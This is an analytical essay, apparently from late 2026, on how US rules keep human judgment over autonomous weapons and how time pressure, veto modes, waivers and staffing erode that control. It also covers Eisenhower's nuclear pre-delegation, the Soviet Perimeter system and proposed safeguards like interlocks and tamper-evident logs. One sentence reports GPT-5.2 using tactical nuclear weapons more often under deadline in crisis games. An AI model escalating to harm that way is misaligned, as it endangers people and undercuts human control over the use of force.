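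This work appears to be behind schedule. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that 29 of the pathway's 64 efforts were unfinished in April 2026, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026). The office in charge had filled three of its ten posts, and the council that coordinates the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. These figures don't show whether the testable requirements are among the unfinished efforts.

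The GAO also surveyed officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the department's responsible AI tenets, and three didn't know whether anyone would monitor the project continuously once it was in use, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The sample is small, and some projects were at an early stage. The tenets themselves have limited force because they come from a 2021 memo, and Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, said that a memo is "not a department instruction".

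Critics of autonomous weapons often ask for "meaningful human control" instead. "Control" is arguably a stronger word than "judgment". The F-15E crew who diverted their missile in 1999 still controlled it in its last seconds, while a crew with no link to its bomb can exercise judgment only before release. But "meaningful" is no more measurable than "appropriate", and Just Security calls the two phrases equally ambiguous.

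Experts disagree on whether "appropriate levels of human judgment" means the same as "meaningful human control". Owen Daniels of CSET, the Georgetown research centre, told Military Times that the first is the Pentagon's term for the second, whereas the Congressional Research Service distinguishes judgment from control. Governments have also struggled to agree on terms. A UN expert group was still discussing draft text and definitions in 2025, and Just Security attributes much of the lack of progress to disagreement over definitions.

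The Pentagon says a human is always in the loop for "critical operational decisions", but nobody has defined "critical". If a force strikes 1,000 targets in a day, an official could treat the decision to begin as critical and each strike as routine. In the same statement, quoted by NDTV, the Pentagon says more clearly that its AI does not "autonomously select or strike targets". This describes current practice and doesn't commit the Pentagon to continuing it. It also covers only AI, so it leaves out older weapons such as the Phalanx gun in automatic mode.

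### A definition that stops at the weapon

Suppose someone starts a program that picks ten vehicles and sends a drone to each, with no human involved after that. Taken separately, each drone fits neither of the directive's main definitions. It is not semi-autonomous, because no operator selected its target, and it is not autonomous, because it engages only the target it is given.

The program can't count as the operator, because the 2023 directive defines an operator as a person. The 2012 version, as quoted by FAS, a science policy group, referred to "human operators" in its definition of an unintended engagement, and the 2023 version dropped the word "human" there.

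A reviewer could avoid the gap by treating the program and the drones as one weapon system, which would then be autonomous and need senior approval. That seems the more sensible reading, but the directive doesn't make it explicit, because it leaves the definition of "weapon system" to the Pentagon's dictionary.

In *Defining Autonomy*, CSIS proposes a definition that would explicitly cover any "agent" that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, whether the agent is inside a munition or is software that commands one. CSIS cites the June 2026 memorandum, NSPM-11, in support, because it treats AI as several layers of technology and requires AI systems themselves to be controllable. If the definition covers only the munition, the software that chooses its targets can bypass the tests and reviews that the munition must pass.

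This is persuasive for software that orders strikes on its own. But CSIS also says that the directive would then cover any agent in the military "whose actions can lead to a kill". That scope is much broader than CSIS's own definition. It could include a program that summarises intelligence reports, and three senior officials couldn't usefully review every such program.

Most planning software in use waits for an officer's approval, so the new definition would not cover it. Once an officer approves a target, the military can say that an operator selected it. The directive lets a semi-autonomous weapon find and identify possible targets, rank the selected ones and time the shot, as long as the operator keeps control over selecting them. It doesn't specify what the operator must know before deciding. A developer who connects planning software to weapons might therefore avoid the senior review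 by including an approval button, even if officers have only a few seconds to use it. No public evidence shows that anyone has done this.

A Just Security article recommends that the Pentagon update its definitions without replacing them. In its example, a brigade sends a swarm of drones after a formation of enemy tanks spotted 20 minutes earlier. The formation counts as a specific target group, so a person has selected the target. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. It is unclear whether the drones may then hunt for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation, and how far the commander who approved the original target is responsible if they hit something unlawful.

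The two main definitions also use different tests. An autonomous weapon "can" select and engage targets, while a semi-autonomous weapon "is intended to" engage only those an operator has selected. A drone appears to meet both definitions if it can choose targets but its owner uses it only with human approval, as reportedly happens with Anduril's Altius.

Just Security also expects autonomy to spread across networks, so that no single weapon contains most of it. Scale AI, for example, promotes "agentic warfare", in which software would plan, test and carry out multi-step actions. Just Security says it is unclear where this would fall in the Pentagon's categories.

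### A duty to allow judgment

The directive's central requirement is that engineers design weapons that *allow* people to exercise judgment. Making people exercise it takes a separate rule, just as one law makes carmakers fit seat belts and another makes people wear them. A weapon that shows its operator clear images and has a working cancel button can meet the design requirement even when the operator approves every target without looking.

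The Department of Defense does place other duties on users. They must act with "appropriate care" and obey the law of war, the rules of engagement and the weapon's safety rules. Commanders must use a weapon in ways that match its testing, training and approval. They must obtain senior review before changing or using an exempt weapon in a way that requires it. A commander can't, for example, let a semi-autonomous drone start choosing its own targets without that review. But these duties don't establish how carefully a person must check a target.

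The military services must also certify that operators have been trained to exercise appropriate judgment. The closest thing to a duty to use that training is in the AI ethics principles that the directive incorporates, which require personnel to exercise "appropriate levels of judgment and care" with AI. This requirement does apply to users, but it again uses the word "appropriate" without giving a way to measure it.

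Local procedures can supply the missing detail. If a unit's procedures require officers to open the original image before approving a target, the directive obliges the commander to follow them when using the weapon. If they only require officers to confirm the target on screen, a quick click may be enough. The directive therefore makes weak procedures as binding as good ones, and outsiders can rarely see which a unit has.

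### The case for flexible wording

No single checking time would suit every use of force. If a ship's radar detects a missile 30 kilometres away, flying at 300 metres a second, the missile will arrive in 100 seconds. If the rule required a three-minute check, the missile would hit the ship before the check was finished. A ten-second minimum would suit the ship but would be far too lax for a planned raid on a house. A compromise of one minute would leave the ship only 40 seconds to destroy the missile and would still be much too short for the raid.

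The available evidence differs as much as the available time. Officers aboard the ship may have only radar tracks and electronic signals. Staff planning the raid may have a week of video, reports from informants and a list of the neighbours. A rule that demanded the same evidence from both would be either impossible for the ship's officers to meet or too easy for the planners.

Detailed rules can also go out of date. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, told NOTUS that new technology can overtake an AI policy within six months. Horowitz said that he and his colleagues wrote the 2023 directive to be adaptable. A rule requiring manual control could put civilians at greater risk if automated guidance is more accurate than a person. The US government claimed this advantage in a March 2018 paper, according to the Congressional Research Service. If rules set a minimum checking time, an enemy who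 knew it could work out how many missiles to fire at once to overwhelm the defence.

These are strong reasons to vary the required level of judgment, but not to leave each level unwritten. Speed limits are lower near schools than on motorways, and drivers know the limit on each. The directive already exempts supervised defences against sudden attacks from senior review, and the Pentagon could likewise set checking requirements by situation. If publishing a number would help an enemy, the Pentagon could classify it and show it to Congress.

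Horowitz defends adaptable wording but also wants firmer law. He told NOTUS that legislation making humans central to decisions about force was "a great example" of where Congress could make a difference.

### Five questions for a rule

An inspector can check compliance with a rule on human control only if the rule specifies who decides, what information they use, which targets the decision covers, how long they have to decide and what record is kept. Rules can differ on these points and still be specific, as two invented examples show.

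For a planned strike on a building, the officer named in the order must compare the target with an image less than 48 hours old and with the list of protected sites. The officer must spend at least three minutes on each building and record which image they used and why they approved the strike.

For a ship's missile defence, the captain may switch on automatic fire for up to ten minutes at a time. The crew must first check that no civilian aircraft are in range. The weapons may fire only at incoming missiles, and the ship must save its radar data and a log of every shot.

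The ship's crew have much less time and information than the officer approving a strike on the building, but an inspector could tell whether either had broken the rule. The requirement for a recent image also addresses the kind of error behind the Minab strike, in which the main targeting database was out of date.

The table applies the five questions to the wordings in use and to the Senate's version of the annual defence bill as it stood in June 2026. NOTUS reports that the bill would forbid the military to use AI to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment".

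| Wording | Who decides | Information | Targets | Time | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Commanders and operators | The weapon's status and next actions, but no set evidence about the target | Targets or groups an operator selected, if semi-autonomous; otherwise those within the approved use | Engagements end when the commander intends; no minimum for checking | Covers approvals and exemptions of weapons, not each strike |
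| "Meaningful human control" | A human | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Pentagon statement, June 2026 | A human | Not stated | "Critical operational decisions", undefined | Not stated | Not stated |
| Senate defence bill | A human | Not stated | Attacks planned with AI | Not stated | Incident and test reports to Congress on autonomous weapons |

"Meaningful human control" does badly partly because it is only a phrase, and a treaty that used it could answer the other questions elsewhere. The bill's main improvement is that it would cover planning software directly. It would also forbid using AI to decide whether to use a nuclear weapon, which is clearer than anything in the directive.

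Congress has done more about records than about the other questions. According to the Congressional Research Service, the defense secretary must report every year until 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, and must tell Congress about any waiver of the directive. The public sees much less. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that officials repeatedly declined to discuss specific weapons in connection with the review. The reports to Congress cover which weapons the Pentagon approved, and don't have to show how long an officer looked at a target.

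### The revision due in September 2026

NSPM-11 ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September 2026, and to review it every year. The Pentagon does not appear to have published an update by early December. Congress may learn of one before the public does, because the defence secretary must notify the defence committees of any change within 30 days and explain it. In October, Daniels still described "appropriate levels of human judgment" as the department's term.

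The memorandum gives some idea of the update's direction. The White House wants the update to respect the chain of command and fit its policy of adopting AI faster while keeping it reliable and controllable. The memorandum doesn't mention human judgment over the use of force, and it refers to human oversight only to criticise other countries for neglecting it.

One definition of controllability is the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed". An operator in veto mode, where the system strikes unless someone stops it, would meet that definition, and so might one who steps in only after the first wrong strike. If the Pentagon replaced "human judgment" with "controllability", it would strengthen the requirement to watch a weapon after activation but weaken the case for approving each strike beforehand.

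Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, wrote to Hegseth a week after the memorandum to ask how the Pentagon would reduce the risks if the revision shortened testing or limited people's ability to exercise judgment (Gallego, 2026). He warned, in a passage quoted by DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), that a wrongful strike could lead an ally to restrict American access to its bases or airspace. An enemy would then have a reason to trick a hastily introduced weapon into carrying out such a strike. Gallego asked for answers by 26 June and had not received any when he spoke to NOTUS that month. Horowitz was less worried, because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons.

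Meanwhile, the Pentagon is going ahead with its Autonomous Warfare Command. Vincent reports that the memo of 30 November set a deadline of 4 December for sending the forces guidance on how to set up the command. The command will begin work under the 2023 wording unless the Pentagon revises it first.

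## How time pressure removes the human step

A rule that sets a minimum checking time works only if officers have that time. Each decision must fit within the engagement window, which runs from the detection of a threat or target to the last moment when acting is useful. Officers must also review proposals at least as fast as the software produces them.

Suppose a truck full of rockets will stay in a clearing for 20 minutes after a sensor detects it, and the nearest armed drone needs 12 minutes to get there. That leaves an engagement window of 8 minutes. A 3-minute check fits if the proposal waits no more than 5 minutes for an officer. When a missile is 40 seconds from a ship, there is no time for a 3-minute check, however many officers are on duty.

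### When the queue grows

In the invented strike cell, the software makes 60 proposals an hour and one officer can check 20, so a single officer falls 40 behind every hour. Three officers can check 60, but the queue still grows because proposals arrive unevenly and officers who are idle in a quiet spell can't work ahead for the next rush. If proposals arrive at random, about 20 will be waiting after ten hours, on average, and the next one will wait about 20 minutes, by which time the truck will have left. With a fourth officer, the queue stays short.

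| Officers | Workload as a share of capacity | What happens to the queue |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300% | Grows by 40 an hour |
| 2 | 150% | Grows by 20 an hour |
| 3 | 100% | Grows slowly, to about 20 after ten hours |
| 4 | 75% | Average wait of about 50 seconds |
| 5 | 60% | Average wait of about 12 seconds |

Four officers can still fall behind if many targets appear at once, perhaps because the enemy planned it that way. With 30 targets, the last two wait 21 minutes before anyone looks at them.

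The commander could instead keep one officer, who checks 20 proposals an hour, and let the other 40 through unchecked. If the officer catches 80% of errors, 0.2 wrong strikes an hour get through among the checked proposals and another two among the unchecked ones. The total is 2.2 wrong strikes an hour, compared with 0.6 when enough officers check everything.

A commander who can't find more officers and doesn't want to lose valid strikes has several other options, all of which militaries have used or permitted. Officers can check targets faster or approve them in batches. The unit can switch from consent mode to veto mode. Leaders can delegate authority in advance, or engineers can let a weapon continue on its own when it loses contact.

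### Faster checks and bigger batches

A faster check is sometimes better. If the cell's only officer spends one minute on each of the 60 proposals, the officer will catch more errors than by fully checking 20 of them, as long as a one-minute check catches more than 27% of errors. But the same reasoning can justify cutting the time again. Lavender's operators reportedly took as little as 20 seconds per target, though the Israeli army disputes such accounts. At that pace, one officer could clear 180 proposals an hour. The strike cell's queue would disappear, and its commander would see that the unit was keeping up but not how many errors it was missing.

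An officer can also save time by approving ten proposals at once. If 5% of proposals are wrong, about 40% of such batches contain at least one wrong target. Rejecting one of these batches also discards about nine valid targets, and reviewing its proposals one by one uses up the time saved.

The Department of Defense lets an operator select a "specific target group" with one decision. This makes sense for aircraft flying together, since identifying one is good evidence about the rest, but much less sense for ten unrelated buildings on the same list.

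### Switching to veto mode

Veto mode removes the queue, because proposals that nobody reviews go ahead. The strike cell with one officer and 40 unchecked proposals is already in veto mode in practice. The US Army chose this option in 2002, when it made automatic operation the default for Patriot.

The Pentagon's 2023 revision of its directive made veto mode easier to use in defensive weapons. Under the 2012 version, a supervised weapon could skip senior review only if people were stationed alongside it to shut it down by hand if it malfunctioned. *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (Scharre, 2023) points out that the revision dropped this condition. Operators can now supervise a base's defences from elsewhere on the network, and the military can put a system like Aegis on an uncrewed vessel without senior review.

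Scharre also noticed that the exemption for weapons that protect uncrewed vehicles and vessels is not limited to sudden or massed attacks, as it is for the defence of bases and crewed ships. Such a weapon can therefore skip the review even if its operators would usually have time to approve each shot.

### Eisenhower's instructions

Under pre-delegation, a leader makes part of the decision before the emergency, with plenty of time but no knowledge of the particular attack. A commander later has to judge whether the leader's conditions have been met.

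President Eisenhower authorised some commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons. He began in the mid-1950s with weapons for defending US territory against air attack, then approved broader instructions for senior officers, including the heads of Strategic Air Command and of US forces in Europe. These instructions covered attacks that left no time, or no way, to reach higher authorities. Burr (2001) published them in *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960*.

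According to the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified US documents, commanders' freedom to use nuclear weapons depended on the target. They could use them without consulting the president against incoming bombers, or against submarines about to launch missiles at the United States. The Archive's *Deployments Had Dangerous Potential Because of Predelegation Arrangements* (2010) describes US war plans involving thousands of air-defence weapons, so even this narrow permission covered a great deal of firepower.

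If Soviet forces attacked the United States and nobody could reach the president, the head of Strategic Air Command had instructions to order an attack on Soviet territory. If they attacked American forces overseas, the commander there could use nuclear weapons against the attackers when the president was out of reach or waiting would mean a catastrophic defeat.

In these last two cases, commanders had to "make every effort" to consult the president, but only as far as was "consistent with the preservation of his command". An officer who believed missiles were minutes away could reasonably decide that even a phone call would take too long.

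Eisenhower tightened the drafts so that nobody would assume the authority "through accident or misinformation". He objected that delegating it to a "local commander would be getting pretty far out". He wanted only six or seven top commanders to read the instructions, and he had a senior Pentagon official meet them to make sure they all understood the text the same way. The authority lapsed as soon as a commander could reach the president or a successor.

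Burr notes, however, that the instructions did not distinguish between nuclear and conventional attacks on US forces abroad, apart from a reference to missiles. If Soviet tanks had overrun American troops in West Germany, the US commander in Europe could have used nuclear weapons first.

Kennedy and Johnson kept essentially the same pre-delegation arrangements, although Johnson publicly denied during the 1964 election campaign that they existed. Blair (1993), in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, wrote that versions of them lasted until at least the mid-1980s and presumably remained in force. The Los Angeles Times' *Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show* cited unnamed sources who said in 1998 that some elements still existed. Under pre-delegation a human still decides, but that person is more junior and may be cut off from anyone able to correct a mistake.

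### Perimeter

The Soviet Union faced the same problem and relied more on automation to address it. On 13 November 1984, American intelligence tracked two Soviet missiles launched 40 minutes apart. Blair identified the launches as a test of the system now called Perimeter, or the Dead Hand. He interviewed Russians who had designed and operated it.

In his account, the general staff first sends a radio station a message containing part of the codes that unlock the missiles. The station can then act without further orders. If its equipment detects both a break in contact with the general staff and nuclear explosions nearby, it composes a launch order and transmits it to special rockets up to 600 miles away. The rockets take off automatically and spend about 30 minutes flying over the missile fields, broadcasting signals that fire the nuclear missiles without any decision by the crews at the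 missile sites. In the 1984 test, one rocket relayed the order to a single missile in Kazakhstan, which flew to a test range in Kamchatka.

Accounts differ on whether a person can stop the sequence. Blair said a small team at the station carried out mechanical procedures while everything else was automatic. But West Hawaii Today (2012) reports that a few duty officers in buried concrete bunkers might have had to decide whether to retaliate. More recent accounts also tend to describe the system as semi-automatic. IEEE Spectrum's *Russia's Doomsday Device Supposedly Still Active and Being Upgraded* says the system would shut down if the line to the general staff stayed open and no further signs of attack appeared for a set time, probably 15 minutes to an hour. If the line went dead, launch authority would pass to whoever was on duty, possibly a 25-year-old junior officer.

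That officer would be in the loop but would have very little information. The sensors would have reported explosions, and nobody at headquarters would be answering. The officer couldn't send someone to look or ask a superior whether the war had already ended.

Perimeter arguably made a hasty launch less likely. A Soviet leader with an unconfirmed warning and only minutes to act might fire for fear of never getting another chance. With Perimeter, the leader could switch the system on and wait, because retaliation no longer depended on anyone in Moscow surviving. The automation would then have left more time for the most important human decision, whether to launch. However, the leader would switch it on during a crisis, when Blair thought the risk of an accidental launch would clearly rise, though he considered the size of that risk unknowable.

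The Soviet Union also kept Perimeter secret, so it could not deter an enemy that did not know it existed. Valery Yarynich, who had worked on the system, later called the secrecy "utter stupidity", according to West Hawaii Today.

### Drones that finish alone

In Ukraine, the human step often disappears because of jamming. Drones carry out about 80% of strike missions on both sides, CSIS reports, and most of them need a constant radio link to an operator. When jamming cuts the link, most crash or drift off course. If a force insists on human control until impact, the number of its drones that arrive therefore depends on how well the enemy can jam them.

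Software that recognises targets and helps with navigation is already routine in Ukraine. It can let a drone that has lost its link to the operator complete an attack on a target the operator had already chosen. The operator approved the target but can no longer call off the attack.

A hypothetical example shows why commanders accept drones that continue an attack after losing their link to the operator. Suppose 100 drones are attacking, 60 lose their links just before impact, and 4% of the targets prove to be wrong in the final seconds. If the 60 continue, they hit about 58 valid targets and 2.4 wrong ones that an operator with a working link could have spared. Making them abort would be worthwhile only if one wrong strike did more harm than 24 valid strikes did good. Soldiers under attack are unlikely to believe that it does, at least on a front line with few civilians.

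Russia's V2U drone can reportedly choose its target without an operator. CSIS says Russia is the closest to full autonomy, but that nobody has fielded a drone that plans its own route, navigates without satellite signals, finds a target and chooses how to strike it. Later in the same paper, however, it describes Russia as "already fielding fully autonomous systems". CSIS is probably using a different standard in each statement. A drone can pick its own target, which is all the US definition of an autonomous weapon requires, and still depend on people for the rest of its mission.

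### Haste written into the rules

Written rules can also remove human checks before anyone is under attack. Under the 2023 directive, any of four senior officials can ask the deputy defense secretary to waive the review of an autonomous weapon "in cases of urgent military need". The directive contains no definition of that phrase and no expiry date for waivers.

The waiver covers only the review. Weapons must still meet the testing requirements and let people exercise appropriate judgment. But senior officials use the review to confirm that a weapon meets these requirements, so waiving it removes one of the main ways of enforcing them.

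Human Rights Watch counts the waiver among the directive's "significant loopholes". Outsiders can't easily tell how much it has mattered. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson said the department had not required any weapon to go through the review. Breaking Defense inferred that either no weapon had qualified for review or every one that did had received a waiver.

According to the targeting doctrine that the Pentagon approved in April 2026, in a passage quoted by NDTV, the speed of future warfare and adversaries' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". This is a forecast and doesn't authorise anyone to remove an operator today. The doctrine also predicts that AI will shorten the time from sensor to shot and "increase the tempo of operations", so part of the speed that might force the military to adopt autonomous systems would come from its own software.

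The Pentagon also acknowledges in the doctrine that relying on AI raises serious moral and legal dilemmas, and it calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines". NDTV reports that the document doesn't supply them.

A third text is a memo on defences against drones, which Defense Secretary Hegseth signed on 28 September 2026. According to ExecutiveGov, it tells commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a counter-drone system. The delays in question are mostly administrative, though the wording could be read as an instruction to shoot sooner. The memo aims to cut approval times for tested equipment from months to days or weeks, and gives lawyers about ten days to review a weapon. The official announcement, *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, published in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer, states that the rules on operational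 use stay the same.

The memo does make refusing a request harder than approving it. An official who refuses must send a signed explanation to the Pentagon's counter-drone task force. In a corrected version dated 5 November, Hegseth required officials to record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction" (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). The published accounts don't mention a matching record of the risk of acting. An unsure official may find it easier to approve.

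Silence still doesn't count as approval. If an official doesn't answer within 30 days, the person who made the request must tell the secretary's office.

Guidance from December 2025 had already given commanders more freedom to act against drones over US bases. According to the Department of War's fact sheet *C-UAS Policy in the U.S. Homeland*, it gives commanders on the ground discretion to defend their airspace against "all manner" of drone threats. A wrong decision there could bring down a harmless drone or endanger other aircraft, but it is not a decision to strike people.

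### How two fast sides can escalate by accident

Suppose two rival states, neither of which wants a war, each watch for an attack and plan to fire back before they lose their weapons. If the first state can decide to fire in 5 minutes instead of 20, the second has less time to notice that something is wrong and respond. The second state therefore shortens its own checks, which gives the first a reason to shorten its checks again.

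Suppose one state's officers mistake a false alarm for a real attack and fire. The other state's officers now see real missiles, and even a perfect check will confirm the attack. Their check protects them against their own false alarms but can't undo the first state's mistake.

Suppose each of two states has ten false alarms a year, a full check catches 99% of them and a short check catches 90%. If both states use full checks, the chance that at least one false alarm gets through in a year is 18%. If one state switches to short checks, the chance rises to 68%, and if both do, it rises to 88%. A state that keeps full checks can't remove the danger created by its rival's short checks, but it would add to that danger by switching too.

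In these invented numbers, every missed alarm leads to an attack. In reality, leaders might do nothing, or respond with a warning or a small strike. Eisenhower and his successors tried to leave room for those choices by not letting commanders attack Soviet territory automatically after an attack on US forces overseas, because they saw a crisis in a place like Berlin as one of the most likely ways for a war to start. The National Security Archive adds that this restraint fitted badly with the first overall US nuclear war plan, which called for massive use of nuclear weapons at the outset, and that nobody knew whether the Soviet Union would have shown similar restraint.

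The best-known evidence that checks matter is Stanislav Petrov's refusal to believe a false missile warning in September 1983. After sunlight reflected off high clouds, the Soviet warning system reported one American missile and then four more. Petrov waited for other evidence instead of passing the warning to his superiors at once, and none came. If procedure had given him no time to wait, or software had passed on the warning automatically, his superiors would have had to find the mistake in less time.

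In Payne's nuclear crisis games, GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons more often under a deadline, but this is weaker support. There is fairly good evidence that haste makes mistakes harder to catch. The evidence is much weaker that two sides' software would react to each other and start a war, and no known war has started that way.

### How often there are hours to spare

People who defend faster approval often use the example of a missile heading for a ship. Critics can reply that most military planning is different, because a target such as a bridge or a headquarters will still be there hours later, so haste is often a choice.

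US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war in Iran. By a rough calculation, checking 1,000 targets for three minutes each would take 50 hours, which just over two officers on duty around the clock could cover in a day. Even a half-hour check of every target would need only about 21 officers on duty at any time, or 28 if they worked at 75% of capacity. Filling three eight-hour shifts at that level would take 84 people. A force that can strike 1,000 targets in a day could probably find 84 people to check them, and it could have checked many of the fixed targets before the war began.

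This calculation understates the difficulty, because the targets would not have arrived evenly and some checks would have needed a lawyer, an image analyst or someone who knew the area. It also doesn't show how long US officers spent on each target. But it suggests that the number of strikes alone would not have prevented a three-minute check.

Officials listed rushed planning among the causes of the strike on the Minab school. The school was a fixed building, and nothing in the public accounts suggests that waiting an hour would have put it out of reach. More time would have helped only if someone had used it to check information from outside the outdated database.

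Commanders can have sound reasons to hurry even when the target won't move. Striking many air-defence sites at once may keep aircrews alive, because the enemy has less time to hide its launchers or shoot back. The deadline then comes from the plan, and the commander can still decide when the operation starts and have officers finish their checks first.

Mobile targets fit the critics' claim less well. A rocket launcher may fire and leave within minutes, and people could die if it escapes. But some vehicles reappear, and staff can often approve a type of strike and the conditions for it in advance, so that only identifying the target is left for the last few minutes. There are no public figures on how many US strikes fall into each group, so the "most" in the critics' claim is unproven.

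Planning software can also create time pressure when the engagement window is long. Army leaders want units using Maven to make 1,000 good decisions an hour. At that rate, a cell of 20 people, the size the 18th Airborne Corps used in its exercises, could give each decision 72 seconds of one person's time if all 20 did nothing else. Some of those decisions only dismiss an obviously useless detection, which takes a few seconds. But giving every decision a three-minute check would take 50 officers working without a pause, or about 67 at the workload that keeps the strike cell's queue short. Officers would be rushed even if the targets stayed in place all day, because the Army had assigned too few people for the number of decisions it wanted.

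## What would make the human step hard to remove

A commander who is short of staff or time can easily drop a check that exists only as a software setting or a line in a unit's procedures. In the invented strike cell, whoever administers the software could switch it from consent mode to veto mode in seconds. The officers might not notice until a strike went ahead without their approval. How long a check lasts therefore depends on who could remove it, how quickly, and who else would notice.

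### Keys, expiry times and records

The Aegis key is a safeguard that is slow to remove, because the weapons receive no voltage until an officer turns it. To bypass it, technicians would have to rewire equipment aboard each ship, in front of the crew. If a navy had 80 such ships and the work took six hours on each, rewiring them all would take 480 hours of work, whereas a single software update could change a setting on all 80 overnight. But the key doesn't restrain a captain who orders the crew to leave it turned.

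A unit that connects planning software directly to its guns could add a similar interlock by running the connection through a switch that an officer has to turn. Removing the human step would then require a technician with access to the wiring.

A military could also require two people to change a mode, as it does to launch a Minuteman missile. In a planning program, one officer could switch from veto mode to the stricter consent mode alone, but switching back would require a second officer from outside the unit. If each officer had a one-in-ten chance of agreeing to an unjustified change, and they judged independently, both would agree one time in 100. The rule would add very little if the second officer worked for the first and nearly always agreed. A ship under missile attack would need an exception, because its captain couldn't wait for a second opinion.

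Expiry times protect against forgetting, because an approval that nobody renews lapses and the weapon doesn't fire. In the earlier example, where civilians have a 2% chance of arriving each hour, a four-hour limit keeps the chance that they are there to about 8%, compared with 38% after a day. A timer could also return a unit from veto mode to consent mode after 30 minutes. Aegis crews do something similar by hand when they turn the key back after a shot. A commander could defeat the limit by renewing every approval without thinking, but each renewal would leave a record.

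Records help only if the people they might embarrass can't secretly rewrite them. A tamper-evident log gives each entry a fingerprint, a short code calculated from the entry and the previous entry's fingerprint. Suppose the strike cell logs 60 approvals in an hour, and someone later alters the 40th to add an image check that never happened. That entry would no longer match its fingerprint. An administrator could hide the mismatch by recalculating the fingerprints of entries 40 to 60, so the unit would also have to send its latest fingerprint to an outside inspector every few minutes. The inspector's copies would then expose the change. Such a log could prove that an officer had an image open for six seconds, but not that the officer looked at it.

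### Keeping enough trained officers

Staffing is the easiest safeguard to undo. If a commander moves two of the strike cell's four officers to other work, the cell can check only 40 proposals an hour instead of 80, without any change to the software. The program could hold back new proposals until an officer is free. A staff shortage would then reduce the number of strikes instead of weakening the checks. Commanders are more likely to notice a drop in strikes, but they might also ask for the limit to be lifted.

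Officers also need to stay good at the job. The *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*, a bill Senator Mark Kelly introduced in the U.S. Senate in June 2026, would require regular tests of whether operators can identify targets and assess threats by hand, with retraining whenever the software changes. It would also let operators report unreliable weapons or poor displays without fear of reprisal.

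A periodic test doesn't show how carefully an officer checks targets ten hours into a shift. To measure that, a unit could add false target proposals to the ordinary queue. If it planted 20 and required the officer to catch at least 12, an officer who catches 80% of errors would fail about 1% of the time, and one who catches 30% would pass about 0.5% of the time. The software would have to block strikes on the planted targets even if the officer approved them, because otherwise the test could kill someone.

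The table sets out who could undo each measure and who would notice.

| Measure | Status | Who could undo it, and how fast | Who would notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key that cuts the voltage | In service on Aegis; a proposal for planning software | Technicians, in hours; a captain who leaves it turned, at once | The crew |
| Two people to loosen a mode | A proposal; Minuteman has two keys for launch | Both officers together, in minutes | Anyone who reviews the log |
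| Approval that expires | A proposal; Aegis crews do it by hand | A commander who keeps renewing it, in seconds | Anyone who reviews the log |
| Tamper-evident log | A proposal | An administrator who turns it off, in seconds | The inspector, when fingerprints stop arriving |
| Enough trained checkers | Varies by unit | A commander, within one shift | The remaining officers |

### What Congress learns afterwards

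Most of these measures would depend on orders that the Pentagon could withdraw. It can also rewrite Directive 3000.09 without Congress's approval, as long as it reports the change afterwards. Its annual report on lethal autonomous weapons and its waiver notices cover decisions it has already made.

The duty to report waivers within 30 days dates from the defence act for fiscal year 2026. *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, in the AGORA database of AI laws, requires the Pentagon to give the reason for the waiver, describe the weapon or technology, and state how long it expects the waiver to last. The notice must be unclassified but can have a classified annex. The section does not hold officials to the duration they state.

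Officials who have to put their reasons in writing may ask for fewer waivers. Committee members can question those officials, demand changes or cut a weapon's funding, but they can't undo past strikes. A weapon that carried out 20 attacks a day under a waiver could complete 600 before the Pentagon had to tell anyone in Congress. A weapon deployed just after one annual report might not appear in the next one for almost a year.

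A unit could also move from consent mode to veto mode within the existing rules without triggering a notice.

Advance notice gives Congress more power. The U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, a bill by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, would let the defence secretary exempt a weapon that no human continuously monitors from the bill's main rules after finding it safer and more reliable than supervised alternatives. He would first have to notify the defence committees and wait 30 days, and an objection from any one of them would block the exemption. If none objected, it would go ahead, so the committees would in effect be in veto mode, though with far more time than an officer watching a missile approach.

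### The bills of 2026

The Senate Armed Services Committee put much of the Coons-Reed bill, and substantial parts of Kelly's, into its draft of the defence act for fiscal year 2027. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the Republican majority accepted the text, which also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomy and AI. The draft would write the directive's "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law and add more detailed requirements, including that operators be able to supervise and stop a weapon and that the weapon record how it selected its targets.

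A statute would be much harder to remove than a directive. The Pentagon needs only a signature to replace a directive, while repealing a law takes votes in both chambers of Congress, usually over months and in public. Even under a statute, officials would decide what "appropriate" means.

Neither the Coons-Reed bill nor Kelly's would require a human to approve every strike. Kelly's bill defines "ultimate human responsibility" to include the ability to supervise, intervene in or end the use of force "when appropriate given system design". An officer in veto mode has that ability, so a unit could drop consent mode and still obey the law.

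The Coons-Reed bill is stricter than the directive in some places and looser in others. It would make officials verify each weapon again after three years, whereas the directive requires a new review only after substantial changes. But only one under secretary would verify weapons, consulting the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs before a weapon enters service, whereas three senior officials must now approve. The bill would also exempt supervised defences against sudden attacks from its requirement to exercise human judgment, while the directive exempts them only from senior review. The bill's separate ban on autonomous weapons using lethal force without appropriate human judgment would still apply to them.

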